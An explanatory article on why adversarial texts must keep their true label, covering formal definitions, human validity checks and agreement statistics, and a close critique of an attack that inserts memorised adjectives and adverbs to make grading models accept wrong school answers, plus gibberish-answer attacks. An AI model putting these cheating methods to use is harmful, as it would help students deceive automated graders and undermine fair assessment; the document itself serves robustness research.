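# Label preservation in adversarial text: why an altered text must keep its true label, and how this is checked

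## What an adversarial text is, and why its true label must not change

An adversarial text is a text that someone has altered, or written from scratch, to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. The model might sort film reviews into positive and negative, filter spam, check claims against an encyclopedia or mark exam answers. Researchers make such texts to find out where a model fails, and other people make them to get past a model for their own gain. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to image recognition, where Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier name the wrong object while people saw no difference. Jia and Liang later applied the idea to text.

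An altered text must keep its true label, which is the class or grade that competent people would give it under the rules of the task. If an edit changes the true label, a model that changes its output to match is correct. Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2022), in *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading*, call this requirement class equivalency. Others call it label preservation.

### The definition

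Let f be the model and h a human judge who gives every text its true label. An edit turns the text x into x'. Then x' is an adversarial text for f when three conditions hold:

1. f(x) = h(x). The model handled the original correctly.
2. h(x') = h(x). The edit left the true label alone.
3. f(x') ≠ h(x'). The model's output on the altered text is wrong.

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, criticized earlier definitions for leaving out the judge, and restored condition 2. They call the judge an "oracle", a process that generates the ground truth for a task. The oracle is a group of people for photographs, and for malicious PDF files it can be a virtual machine that opens the file to reveal what it does.

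The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) has the same three conditions and also limits the size of the change. Its human judge has an extra label, 0, for nonsensical input, and neither x nor x' may receive it. A nonsensical text has no right answer, so a model can't get it wrong. This rule matters a good deal for text because attacks on text do produce nonsense. Human judges put 30% of the altered texts they saw from the attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) into that category.

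An attack program has no access to h. It uses a stored label y for the original text and checks that f(x) = y and f(x') ≠ y. Using y after the edit is valid only if condition 2 holds, which the program does not test.

An invented exam answer shows what can go wrong. The question is why ice floats on water, and a student has the physics backwards.

| Answer | Teacher's mark | Model's mark |
|---|---|---|
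| Because ice is denser than water. | incorrect | incorrect |
| Because ice is naturally denser than water. | incorrect | correct |
| Because ice is less dense than water. | correct | correct |

After "naturally" is added, the answer is still wrong but the model marks it correct, which is a real fault in the model. Changing "denser" to "less dense" makes the answer right, so the model's new grade matches the teacher's. The program counts both changes as successful attacks because the output moved from "incorrect" to "correct" each time, even though the model was right in the second case.

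A search program might well make that second edit and count it as an attack, although no person would. The program tries replacements until the model's output changes, and when the model is good, the edits that change its output tend to be those that change the text's true label.

### Pixels and words

Research on images could get by without stating condition 2, for a reason that Wang and colleagues work out. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can nudge each number by a small amount. A common rule caps the change to any single pixel at some small ε, on the intuition that no change of that size could alter what the picture shows. Behind the rule lies an assumption about the judge, namely that h is continuous almost everywhere:

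P( h(x') = h(x) | d(x, x') < δ ) = 1

Here d is the distance between two inputs as the judge perceives it, and δ is a small positive number. If two pictures are close enough in this sense, people give them the same label with probability 1. For example, people still recognize a panda in a photograph after a little noise is added. Condition 2 then follows from the size limit, so one can drop it.

In practice, attackers measure distance in pixels rather than by how different the images look to people, so the guarantee is only approximate. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that this classifier got wrong. Those images were invalid although they respected the size limit, and a model that matched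 human judgement perfectly would be marked wrong on them.

The assumption has no basis in text, because words are discrete and "good" cannot be moved one per cent of the way towards "bad". Zhang and colleagues point out that deleting a negation reverses the sentiment of a sentence, whereas altering individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. Deleting "not" removes only three letters, which is a small change by any count of characters. Readers can also see every edit. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different strings are never indistinguishable in the way that two images can be. An attacker of a text model therefore needs another way to keep the true label fixed, and a way to check that it has not changed.

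### Constraints on the edit

Morris and colleagues propose that a successful adversarial text should fool the model and also pass yes-or-no tests on the pair (x, x'). They sort the tests into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

A semantics constraint requires x' to mean what x means, so changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" breaks it. A grammaticality constraint forbids edits that make the grammar worse, such as "Shall I compares thee". An overlap constraint limits how far the two strings may differ character by character, for instance by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. A line full of spellings like "5umm3r's" breaks it, even if a patient reader can still make out the words. A non-suspicion constraint requires the text to show no signs of tampering. "Am I gonna compare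 thee" keeps the sense and passes as grammatical, but it breaks this constraint because Shakespeare never used "gonna". Non-suspicion depends heavily on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework can look very odd in an academic paper.

Class equivalency is the reason for the first item on the list, though it is not listed separately. Morris and colleagues write that attacks constrain meaning as a way to keep the correct output the same.

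The attacker's goal determines how many of the four an attack has to respect. The categories here build on *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which sorts attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways no person could detect. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers know the stream is pirated and only want to watch the fight. Someone who hides a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement needs a recording that sounds innocent, but it need not resemble any earlier recording. Spammers and malware authors can write whatever they like as long as the spam still promotes its product and the malware still runs. A thief who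 wants to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition can hold anything up to the camera.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker needed to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. This is a problem for much of the image literature, which had justified its small perturbations on security grounds.

The true label, by contrast, stays the same in every example on their list. The stream still shows the boxing match, the email is still spam, and the thief is still not the owner of the phone. The spammer and the thief may have no original x to start from, and for them conditions 1 and 2 reduce to requiring that the input really be the kind of thing the system should catch. A student who wants credit for a wrong answer is in much the same position. Clumsy grammar may not lower the student's mark if the examiner marks only content, but if an edit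 made the answer right, the student would no longer be cheating.

### Same meaning and same label

Most attacks on text try to preserve the true label by preserving the meaning. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) reasons that if the attacker replaces words only with synonyms, the meaning stays the same, so the oracle's output should not change. However, replacing words with synonyms is not a reliable way to preserve meaning. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the example of "the whole race of human kind", where "competition" is a synonym for a different sense of "race".

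The substitution of meaning for label is visible in one of the best-known attacks, TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built to swap words for near-synonyms until a classifier errs. They list three requirements beyond fooling the model. People should still give the text the same label, it should mean the same, and it should read naturally. Their formal definition of a valid example then has two terms:

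F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

F is the model under attack, Sim is an automatic similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker accepts. The human label has dropped out, and the score stands in for it while the attack runs. (They did put a sample of the results before human judges afterwards.)

Semantic equivalence, the requirement that the altered text mean the same as the original, is usually the stricter of the two, and a text that meets it will nearly always keep its label. But neither requirement guarantees the other. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label, because the label depends on the age of the words. An example from the grading study by Filighera and colleagues shows a change in meaning that leaves the label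 the same. Asked why the root of a germinating seed grows first, a student answered that it needs to help the plant stand up. Adding "immediately" before "needs" changes the claim slightly, but the answer is just as wrong, since the root grows first to take up water.

Whether an edit preserves the label depends on both the text and the task. Using "wherefore" in an attack on a spam filter would not change the label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) accounts for this by defining an adversarial text as valid if people perceive the same "semantic properties of interest" in it as in the original. For a film review, the property of interest is whether the reviewer liked the film, and the lead actor's name can change without affecting it. The paper distinguishes validity from naturalness, the impression that a person wrote the text. "Because ice is naturally denser than water"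 sounds stilted but is still valid.

### Gold labels and human checks

The judge h in the definition gives the true label of every text, but researchers have only the gold label, the one stored in the dataset, which is sometimes wrong. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes a bad case in DetectRL, a benchmark for programs that tell machine-written text from human writing. In one of its prepared evaluation sets, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human, exactly a third, contained machine-written text. The matching training set had nearly the same share, 10,847 of 32,574. The source corpus was sound, but the benchmark's makers introduced the error when they split it into sets.

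On a record like that, the scoring marks the correct output, "machine", as an error and the incorrect output, "human", as correct. A detector that outputs "human" also makes the text eligible for attack. If an edit then changes the output to "machine", the scoring counts the detector as fooled even though its answer is now right. The edit preserved the true label, so checking the edit alone would not reveal that condition 1 had failed.

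To test condition 2, researchers show altered texts to people and ask for the label. The validity rate is the share of adversarial texts whose true label people judge unchanged. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) counts a rewritten claim as label-preserving if the annotator's verdict matches the gold label, which held for 90.22% of claims after excluding the weaker rewriting techniques. With this method, a mistake in the gold label would look like a label change caused by the rewriting. Jin and colleagues had people classify original and altered texts shuffled together, so that they could compare the human labels for both.

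The validity rate corrects the attack success rate, which papers on attacks often report. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies once they are altered. Suppose an attack starts from 1,000 texts that the model classified correctly and flips the output on 800 of them, for an apparent success rate of 80%. Readers then judge that 600 of those 800 texts, or 75%, kept their true label.

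1,000 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 600

The attack has shown 600 real failures, or 60%. For the other 200 texts, readers either gave a new label or could not settle on one. In a task with two classes, a clear change of label means the model was right. An attack of this kind might achieve more than 60%, because the program stopped at the first flip it found. Under a stricter rule, it might have gone on to find a valid flip for some of those 200 texts.

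Counting only the altered texts that keep their true label can greatly lower an attack's measured success rate. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports an experiment in which people changed words to try to fool a sentiment classifier. They flipped its output in about half of the cases, but other people judged that only 58% of those texts had kept their sentiment, so about 29 in every 100 attempts were valid successes.

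Readers also seldom see all the altered texts. For *LBA* (2026), an attack that works with few queries to the model, ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts per attack and dataset. If the 75% in the calculation above came from a sample of 50, ordinary sampling error would put the real rate between about 63% and 87%, and the number of valid successes between roughly 500 and 700. Having ten readers makes the label of each text more certain but doesn't reduce the sampling error that comes from using only 50 texts.

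Readers also disagree with one another, and a plain percentage of agreement can hide how badly. The usual remedy is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the raters, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two raters each label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on 0 for five items and on 1 for one item, and they disagree on the other four, so D_o is 4/10, or 0.4. Their twenty labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), which is about 0.442. This is D_e. Alpha is therefore 1 − D_o/D_e = 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095.

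Sixty per cent agreement was hardly better than chance, because both raters mostly answered 0 whatever they were looking at. Checks on label preservation can have the same problem. If most edits are harmless, two inattentive readers who nearly always answer "label unchanged" will agree most of the time, but their answers will be almost useless for finding the texts whose labels changed. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of labels. The three annotators who checked altered mathematical solutions for *EST-PRM* (2026) reached 0.82.

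Wang and colleagues assume a noise-free oracle, and the three conditions above assume a single h that gives each text one answer. A low alpha casts doubt on both assumptions. If competent readers cannot agree on a text, it may have no true label for the edit to preserve, and then it makes little sense to call the model right or fooled. A high alpha does not prove that the label is correct, because readers can share a mistake.

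### Robustness figures and training data

If nobody enforces the requirement that altered texts keep their true labels, robustness figures become misleading. A model that withstands careful attacks can look fragile, and an attack can rank higher by loosening its own checks. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's tests of meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

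The second concerns training. Developers often add adversarial texts to a model's training data so that it learns to resist them, and they give each altered text the label of its original. In doing so, they assume condition 2 holds without checking it. In the exam example, this would pair "Because ice is less dense than water" with the label "incorrect" and teach the grading model to reject the right answer. Morris and colleagues tried such training on a film-review classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model. Adding TextFooler's examples slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding examples from the stricter version slightly raised it. Wrong labels are a likely cause of the difference but not the only possible one, because TextFooler also contributed 7,382 texts and the stricter version only 825.

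## Adjectives and adverbs added to wrong school answers

In a study released as a preprint in 2022 and later published in a journal, Filighera and colleagues required class equivalency in their attack on grading software, meaning that the edit had to leave a wrong answer wrong. They then had experienced graders mark the altered answers. On average, the graders gave these no more credit than the originals. A few answers could still have become right, and given the graders' marks, it is also unclear how many had been wrong in the first place.

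### How the attack works

Automatic short answer grading systems score the content of free-text answers, from a phrase to a few paragraphs long. Students trying to cheat such a system in an exam cannot see inside the model or read its probabilities. They have no time to run a search program, and they don't know beforehand what they will write. But the same model may have marked their homework all term, so they may know which answers it accepted.

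Filighera and colleagues therefore looked for words that a student could learn in advance and drop into any answer. (A fixed string of nonsense can also fool a grading model, but a person who reads it will suspect cheating at once.) Their program works in four steps:

1. It goes through the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts in which every word carries a part-of-speech tag, and collects adjectives that stand directly before a noun or pronoun and adverbs that stand directly before a verb.
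2. It deletes stop words, the very common words that language software often discards, along with words such as "not" that invert a meaning. It keeps the 100 most frequent of the rest.
3. It takes answers that the model rightly marked wrong and inserts one word at a time, trying adjectives before every noun and pronoun and adverbs before every verb.
4. It submits each variant to the model, keeps those that the model now marks correct, and counts which words succeeded most often.

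Only the filter in step 2 protects the true label. It guards against "not", which could turn a statement that contradicts the right answer into the right answer. After the filter runs, the program does not check whether each answer is still wrong.

The seed answer from the previous section, "The root grew because it needs to help the plant stand up", has three places for an adjective and four for an adverb. With a hundred words to try in each place, the program can make up to 700 variants, such as one beginning "The green root grew", and only one has to succeed. Putting "immediately" before "needs" changed the model's mark from incorrect to correct.

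### Losses in accuracy

The main test used SciEntsBank, a public collection of schoolchildren's answers to science questions. Filighera and colleagues used it to train two language models, BERT and the newer, larger T5, as graders. They attacked both models on three test sets: one with new answers to familiar questions, one with new questions, and one with questions from new subjects.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers flipped | Attack success rate |
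|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers | BERT | 83.5% | 73.1% | 26 | 12.5% |
| New answers | T5 | 82.7% | 66.3% | 41 | 19.9% |
| New questions | BERT | 65.5% | 48.9% | 61 | 25.3% |
| New questions | T5 | 75.5% | 54.6% | 77 | 27.7% |
| New subjects | BERT | 76.0% | 60.7% | 342 | 20.2% |
| New subjects | T5 | 72.4% | 55.4% | 379 | 23.5% |

Accuracy on wrong answers alone fell by 10 to 21 percentage points. The losses match the number of flipped answers divided by the number of answers labeled "incorrect" in each test set. Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013) report 249, 368 and 2,228 such answers in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*. The attack success rates follow from the same numbers. TextFooler, the synonym attack from the previous section, lowered BERT's accuracy slightly less on all three sets.

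An answer counts as flipped if any of its variants succeeded. On the new subjects, the program found 19,481 successful variants against BERT from only 342 answers, about 57 per answer. The table therefore shows the results of an exhaustive search, and a student who had memorized five words would flip fewer answers.

The added words lead models to accept wrong answers partly because of patterns in the training data. Correct answers in SciEntsBank contain 1.1 adjectives on average, and incorrect ones contain 0.8. "Higher", one of the ten most successful adjectives, appears 75 times in correct training answers, 14 times in incorrect ones and 13 times in answers that contradict the reference. Others on the list, such as "entire" and "considerable", never appear in the training answers. Filighera and colleagues suggest that some of these rare words work because they resemble common ones, as "entire"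 resembles "complete".

BERT and T5 are now outdated as graders, though the method of checking the true label is much less so. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which marked student work from a prompt with no marked examples. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) ran 17 open-weight language models on SciEntsBank. A model that never trained on SciEntsBank cannot have learned that "higher" goes with good marks there, so the particular words in this attack probably matter little now. Newer graders have other weaknesses. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) found one that resisted instructions hidden in answers but was sensitive to synonyms.

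### Asking only for an unchanged class

Filighera and colleagues do not require an altered answer to keep its meaning, and they justify this by comparing their method with a stricter one. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for search-and-replace rules that cause errors while preserving meaning. Their program generates paraphrases by translating a sentence into Portuguese or French and back. It scores each paraphrase by its probability under the translation system, relative to that of the original sentence, and drops those below a threshold set from crowd workers' judgements. When a paraphrase changes the model's output, the program turns the edit into a general rule, which it keeps only if an estimated 90% or more of the resulting sentences mean the same as before.

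The rules that remain are simple. One adds a second question mark to the end of a question, which made a reading-comprehension model get 3% of its previously correct answers wrong. Another changes "color" to "colour" in questions about photographs. In sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a review is favourable, changing "is" to "was" flipped 4% of the correct predictions.

Filighera and colleagues attribute this range of 1 to 4% to the requirement of strict equivalence, and argue that a looser requirement allows more successful edits. That is plausible, since adding "immediately" would fail a strict test of meaning, but the figures are not comparable with those for the grading attack. Each percentage from Ribeiro and colleagues is for a single rule, applied once to every text that fits it. Four of their rules for questions about photographs together flipped more than 10% of the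 predictions, and the sets of up to ten rules that human experts approved flipped 14.2% on that task and 10.9% in sentiment analysis. The grading attack had hundreds of tries at each answer. Some of its advantage must come from the number of tries, and nobody has measured how much comes from the looser requirement.

The stricter requirement still leaves a need for human checks. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 26 people with graduate training in the field the 20 best rules for each task. On average, the experts accepted 8.69 rules as preserving meaning for questions about photographs and 17.32 for sentiment analysis. The rejected rules included one that replaced "on" with "in", which had passed the automatic filter.

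Whether the looser requirement works depends heavily on the task. Filighera and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail in sentiment analysis, because reviewers express their opinions largely through adjectives and adverbs. In the invented review "The film has an ending you will remember", adding "terrible" before "ending" turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one. A filter for negating words would not catch this, because "terrible" is not one. They also warn that the attack may not suit language exams, where examiners also mark word choice. In a science test the mark depends on facts, which most adjectives don't change.

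Adding an adjective or adverb can sometimes make a wrong answer right, and the attack may tend to find these cases. Dzikovska and colleagues treat grading as a question of entailment, meaning whether someone who read the question and the student's answer would conclude that the reference answer is true. An added word usually adds a claim, and an answer that claims more can entail more. If the answer was wrong only because something was missing, one word might supply it. For example, if a student is asked what happens when you tighten a guitar string and writes "It makes a sound," most teachers would mark the answer correct once "higher" was added before "sound".

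"Higher" was one of the most successful words in the attack. It is common in correct answers, perhaps because several of the questions require it. If so, adding it could make a wrong answer correct. The argument that an inserted adjective is unlikely to do this may hold for most of the word list, but it is weakest for words like "higher".

### Seven graders and thirty answers

Filighera and colleagues also tested the argument with seven people who routinely graded short answers at universities, mostly in computer science. They randomly assigned four graders to mark 30 original answers and three to mark the same answers with one word inserted in each. All the graders saw the question and the reference answer, and knew that some answers might contain manipulations meant to fool a grading program.

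The answers came from successful attacks on T5. For each question, the researchers randomly drew one student answer and one successful variant of it. They then took the shortest answers that did not refer to a graph or table: 12 from the test set of new answers, 8 from the new questions and 10 from the new subjects.

Graders rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, naturalness and mistrust. Correctness meant how accurately and completely the answer dealt with the question. Naturalness meant how likely a person was to have written the text, judging by form alone. Mistrust meant how strongly the grader believed the student was trying to cheat a grading system. Graders who gave a 4 or 5 for mistrust also had to say whether they would act on it, for example by speaking to the student. The survey took 53 minutes on average and produced 120 ratings of original answers and 90 of altered answers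 on each scale.

| Scale | Mean, originals | Mean, altered | Alpha, originals | Alpha, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.01 | 2.81 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Naturalness | 3.68 | 3.09 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Mistrust | 1.85 | 1.99 | 0.13 | −0.11 |

Correctness ratings fell slightly after the edit, as the authors had hoped. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was highest on this scale but still below 0.67, the more lenient of the usual benchmarks. The authors were not surprised, because graders of short answers have long been known to disagree.

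### A test with a margin

A fall from 3.01 to 2.81 in a sample of 30 answers could be due to chance, and the true effect could be a rise. An ordinary significance test would not settle this. It measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and in a small sample, even a real difference often produces unsurprising data. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, complains that psychologists regularly take a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

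His remedy, which Filighera and colleagues adopted, is to start from the opposite assumption, that the effect exists, and test whether the data rule it out. No sample can show that an effect is exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose the smallest effect worth ruling out. Filighera and colleagues chose half a point on the five-point scale, so they started by assuming that the inserted words raise correctness by at least 0.5. They only had to rule out a rise, because a wrong answer that gets worse is still wrong, so they tested in one direction.

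The calculation uses each answer's average score over the graders who saw it, giving 30 scores for the originals and 30 for the altered versions. Half a point, the margin, is added to each original's score. A Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores and not how far apart they are, then compares every original with every altered answer and counts which has the higher score. If the inserted words had raised scores by half a point, the added margin would cancel the gain, and each side should win about 450 of the 900 comparisons. The originals won 597.5, with a tie counting as half a win. If the rise were half a point, they would do that well by chance only about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015), so the test rejects a rise of half a point or more.

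A smaller rise remains possible. Lakens advises researchers to fix the margin in advance and to base it, where they can, on the smallest effect that would matter. Filighera and colleagues give no reason for choosing half a point, and it is hard to think of a good one. Label preservation depends on whether an individual answer changes from wrong to right, and no particular rise in the average corresponds to that.

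The altered answers read less naturally, with the mean rating falling by about 0.6 (p = 0.004 in an ordinary one-sided test). The insertions are often clumsy. For example, one altered answer to a question about why sand and flour separate in water reads "Because one is heavy and high one is not". The authors expect that students would place the words better than their program did.

For mistrust, the authors again used a margin of half a point and ruled out a rise of that size (p = 0.031). They concluded that the altered answers did not seem more suspicious to graders. The evidence for this is weaker than for correctness, because the observed mean rose from 1.85 to 1.99, and the authors concede that only a larger study could rule out a slight increase. The alphas are also close to zero, so the graders had no shared idea of what cheating would look like.

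Graders who read the unmanipulated originals tended to suspect the answers that were badly written or wrong. One grader said it was hard to tell unnatural answers from bad English. In practice, such suspicion would fall on weak students and those who struggle with the language.

### What the averages can hide

Suppose that three of the thirty answers went from a 1 to a 5 because the inserted word repaired them, and that the other 27 lost two thirds of a point each because they now read badly. The mean changes by

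(3 × 4 − 27 × 2/3) / 30 = (12 − 18) / 30 = −0.2

which is the change that Filighera and colleagues observed. One answer in ten would have become correct, and the averages would look just as they do in the table. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened. But the naturalness scores make a general loss of goodwill believable, and a test based on the order of scores is especially insensitive to a few large jumps.

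The comparison is also uncertain because different people marked the two sets. If the three graders of the altered answers were half a point stricter than the other four, a real rise of 0.3 would appear as a fall of 0.2. Random assignment guards against this in a large study, but with only seven graders, one group can easily end up stricter. The p-value doesn't account for this risk, because its calculation averages the marks across graders and treats only the answers as a sample.

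The two groups of graders seem to have differed in temperament. Those who saw the original answers gave a 4 or 5 for mistrust 17 times and wanted to take action in 14 of those cases. Those who saw the altered answers gave such ratings 16 times and wanted to act in only 5. The unaltered answers are unlikely to have deserved the harsher response, so the first group probably included people who were quicker to discipline students, and such people may also mark differently.

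The sample is also narrow. The attack on T5 produced 17,116 successful variants of 497 SciEntsBank answers, and the graders saw 30 of those variants. They saw none from the attack on BERT or from the study's three other datasets, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it. T5 lost 21.8 points on the paraphrase data, more than on any of the SciEntsBank sets, and no person checked whether those variants kept their true labels.

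Choosing the shortest answers saved the graders time, but it could have biased the result in either direction. One extra word makes up a larger share of a short answer, so it may be more likely to change the mark. However, a longer answer may contain nearly everything the question asks for and need only one more word to be complete.

### Wrong answers that graders thought right

The four expert graders often disagreed with the gold labels even on the unaltered answers. All thirty originals were labeled wrong, but 48 of the graders' 120 correctness ratings (40%) were a 4 or a 5, and 23 of those were a 5. Only 42 were a 1 or a 2. For the altered answers, 30 of the 90 ratings were a 4 or a 5.

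Much of the gap probably comes from what "incorrect" means in this dataset. SciEntsBank originally had five labels, and Filighera and colleagues used a version with three: correct, contradictory and incorrect. Dzikovska and colleagues created the incorrect class by merging partially correct but incomplete answers, irrelevant answers, and replies such as "I don't know". In the test sets, 1,274 of the 2,845 answers in this class (45%) are partially correct. A grader with a five-point scale can reasonably give such an answer a 3 or a 4.

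One of the thirty originals shows how this happens. The question is how a geologist called Phil should test a rock for calcite, and what he would observe. The reference answer is to put acid on the rock and look for fizzing. The student's answer, a garbled sentence, has Phil put vinegar on the rock to see if there is calcite, but doesn't mention fizzing. The label "incorrect" is harsh, because the student answered half of the question.

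The labels also come from a strict rule, described by Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew (2012) in *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions*. Earlier annotators had split each reference answer into facets, roughly a pair of key terms and the relation between them, and had recorded whether the student understood each one. They agreed 86.2% of the time, with a kappa (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.728. An answer counted as correct only if the student had understood every expected facet. An answer that gave the main idea but left out one detail would therefore fall short, though many teachers would accept it. The automatic conversion from facets to labels also made some errors, so one of the organizers later checked the whole test set by hand. The strictness of the rule therefore probably accounts for more of the gap than plain mistakes do.

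The attack succeeds mostly on answers that the model had classified with low confidence. BERT gave most wrong answers a probability between 0.8 and 1 of being incorrect, but for most of those that the attack later flipped, the probability was between 0.45 and 0.65. The survey used answers that had fooled T5, and T5 had very likely classified the original versions with low confidence too. If a model's confidence is at all related to the quality of an answer, a sample of successful attacks will contain a larger share of nearly right answers than the whole dataset.

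This affects how to count the successes. If an original answer was right, the model's first mark was wrong and the inserted word led it to the right one. If the original was half right, full marks are still wrong under the dataset's rule, but that is a smaller error than passing a student who knows nothing. The 40% can't be used to estimate how often either happened, because it counts ratings rather than answers, a 4 need not mean "correct", and the graders often disagreed.

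High starting marks also weaken the margin test. An answer that already has a 5 cannot rise, so it can only lower the average or leave it unchanged. The more such answers the sample contains, the easier it is to show that correctness did not go up. The test would have been harder to pass, and more informative, on answers the graders agreed were wrong.

### A paired check, answer by answer

Filighera and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect minor effects. All their graders worked in engineering fields at a university, and none was a native English speaker. American schoolteachers might be better at telling a manipulated answer from a badly written one. The researchers expect the graders' backgrounds to matter more for naturalness than for correctness. They also note that other kinds of grading model might be much less sensitive to the attack.

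A larger survey of the same design would estimate the average more precisely, but it would not show whether individual answers had changed their label. That would require the same pool of graders to mark both versions of every answer. Some graders would see half the answers in their original form and the other half with the inserted word, and the rest would see the reverse. A strict grader would then lower the marks of original and altered answers equally.

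The graders would also use the dataset's own categories instead of a five-point scale, so that "partially correct" has a fixed meaning. The researchers would first exclude any original answer that the graders judged correct and report it separately as a doubtful gold label. They would then calculate the percentage of the remaining answers that went from wrong to right after being altered, and subtract it from 100% to get the validity rate.

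Two kinds of control would make the count easier to interpret. Some pairs should contain the same text twice, to show how often different graders give identical answers different labels. In other pairs, the added word should correct the answer, as "higher" does in the guitar answer, to test whether graders notice. The sample should also include long answers, and extra cases in which the inserted word appears in the reference answer, since those are the most likely to have changed their label.

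Pairing would help with the averages as well. For two sets of scores with the same standard deviation SD and a correlation r between the paired scores, the variance of the difference within a pair is

SD² + SD² − 2 × r × SD × SD = 2 × SD² × (1 − r)

If good originals mostly stay good and bad ones mostly stay bad, r is high. At r = 0.8 the variance is a fifth of that for unrelated answers, so the same number of answers gives a much more precise result. Filighera and colleagues had two versions of each answer but analysed them as if they were unrelated.

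Checking more answers gives a tighter limit on the share that became right. If none of 30 answers became right, the true share could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 did, it could be at most about 1%. At the original survey's pace of a little under two minutes per answer, having three graders mark each version of 300 answers would take about 53 hours in total. A research group could pay for that, but it is a lot to ask of volunteers.

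Some answers would remain undecided even then. An alpha of about 0.5 for correctness means that graders will disagree about whether a fair number of the original answers were wrong, and for those answers they cannot establish that the altered version kept its label.

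## Test answers designed to be wrong

Marking answers by hand is slow, and graders often disagree. Several research groups have tried to avoid hand marking by generating answers that should all be wrong, such as random strings of letters. Often there is no original answer, so, as with the spammer's email, it is enough that h(x') is "wrong" for every text x' the procedure can produce. Whether this condition holds depends on the procedure and the marking rules.

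### Random and shuffled words

Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, tested two grading systems on 25,000 artificial answers. They ruled out the usual attacks that preserve meaning, because a correct answer that keeps its meaning is still correct. Their questions came from ASAP-SAS, a public collection of ten exam questions with student answers scored from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 3. They made 1,000 answers with each of 25 procedures. Some procedures drew letters or words at random. Others strung together fragments of up to five words or characters, taken from general English texts or real student answers. One listed nouns, one shuffled the words of correct answers, and one had GPT-2, an early language model, continue the opening words of student answers.

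An answer counted as accepted if the system gave it a score above zero. The first system, which looks for sequences of characters and words, accepted about 23% of the answers on average, and the second, a neural network, accepted about 47%. The figure reached 60% for shuffled answers. Each system had one question on which it accepted more than 90% of the answers made of random letters. The first system gave full marks to the string in the paper's title, apparently because the string contains pairs of letters, such as "kg", that are common in correct answers.

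An answer made of random letters is almost certainly wrong. If each character is one of 26 letters or a space, the chance of "bamboo" appearing at a given position is 1 in 27⁶, or about 1 in 387 million. The chance that any of a thousand 300-character answers contains the word is less than one in a thousand.

Text assembled from student answers is more likely to be correct by accident, and Ding and colleagues took precautions against this. In a pilot they used a model that predicts each word from the ones before it, but dropped it because many of its answers had correct content. They restricted the word lists to nouns so that the lists would not form a comprehensible answer by accident, and they did not train GPT-2 on the exam questions. They do not report having people mark the answers to check that these precautions were enough.

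The answers made from five-word fragments may not have been wrong. One question asks how pandas resemble koalas and how both differ from pythons. An artificial answer printed in the paper contains an unbroken phrase that calls pandas and koalas specialists, and a sentence quoted elsewhere in the paper gives that as the similarity. The rest of the answer is gibberish, but a marker who looks only for content might give it one point out of two, which is enough for an answer to count as accepted.

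Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues later repeated these constructions in four languages in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*. On one English question, their grading model accepted 43% of the answers made from single words and 57% of those made from five-word fragments. On another, the figures were 57% and 78%. Without human marks, there is no way to tell whether longer fragments fool the model more often or contain more of the right answer.

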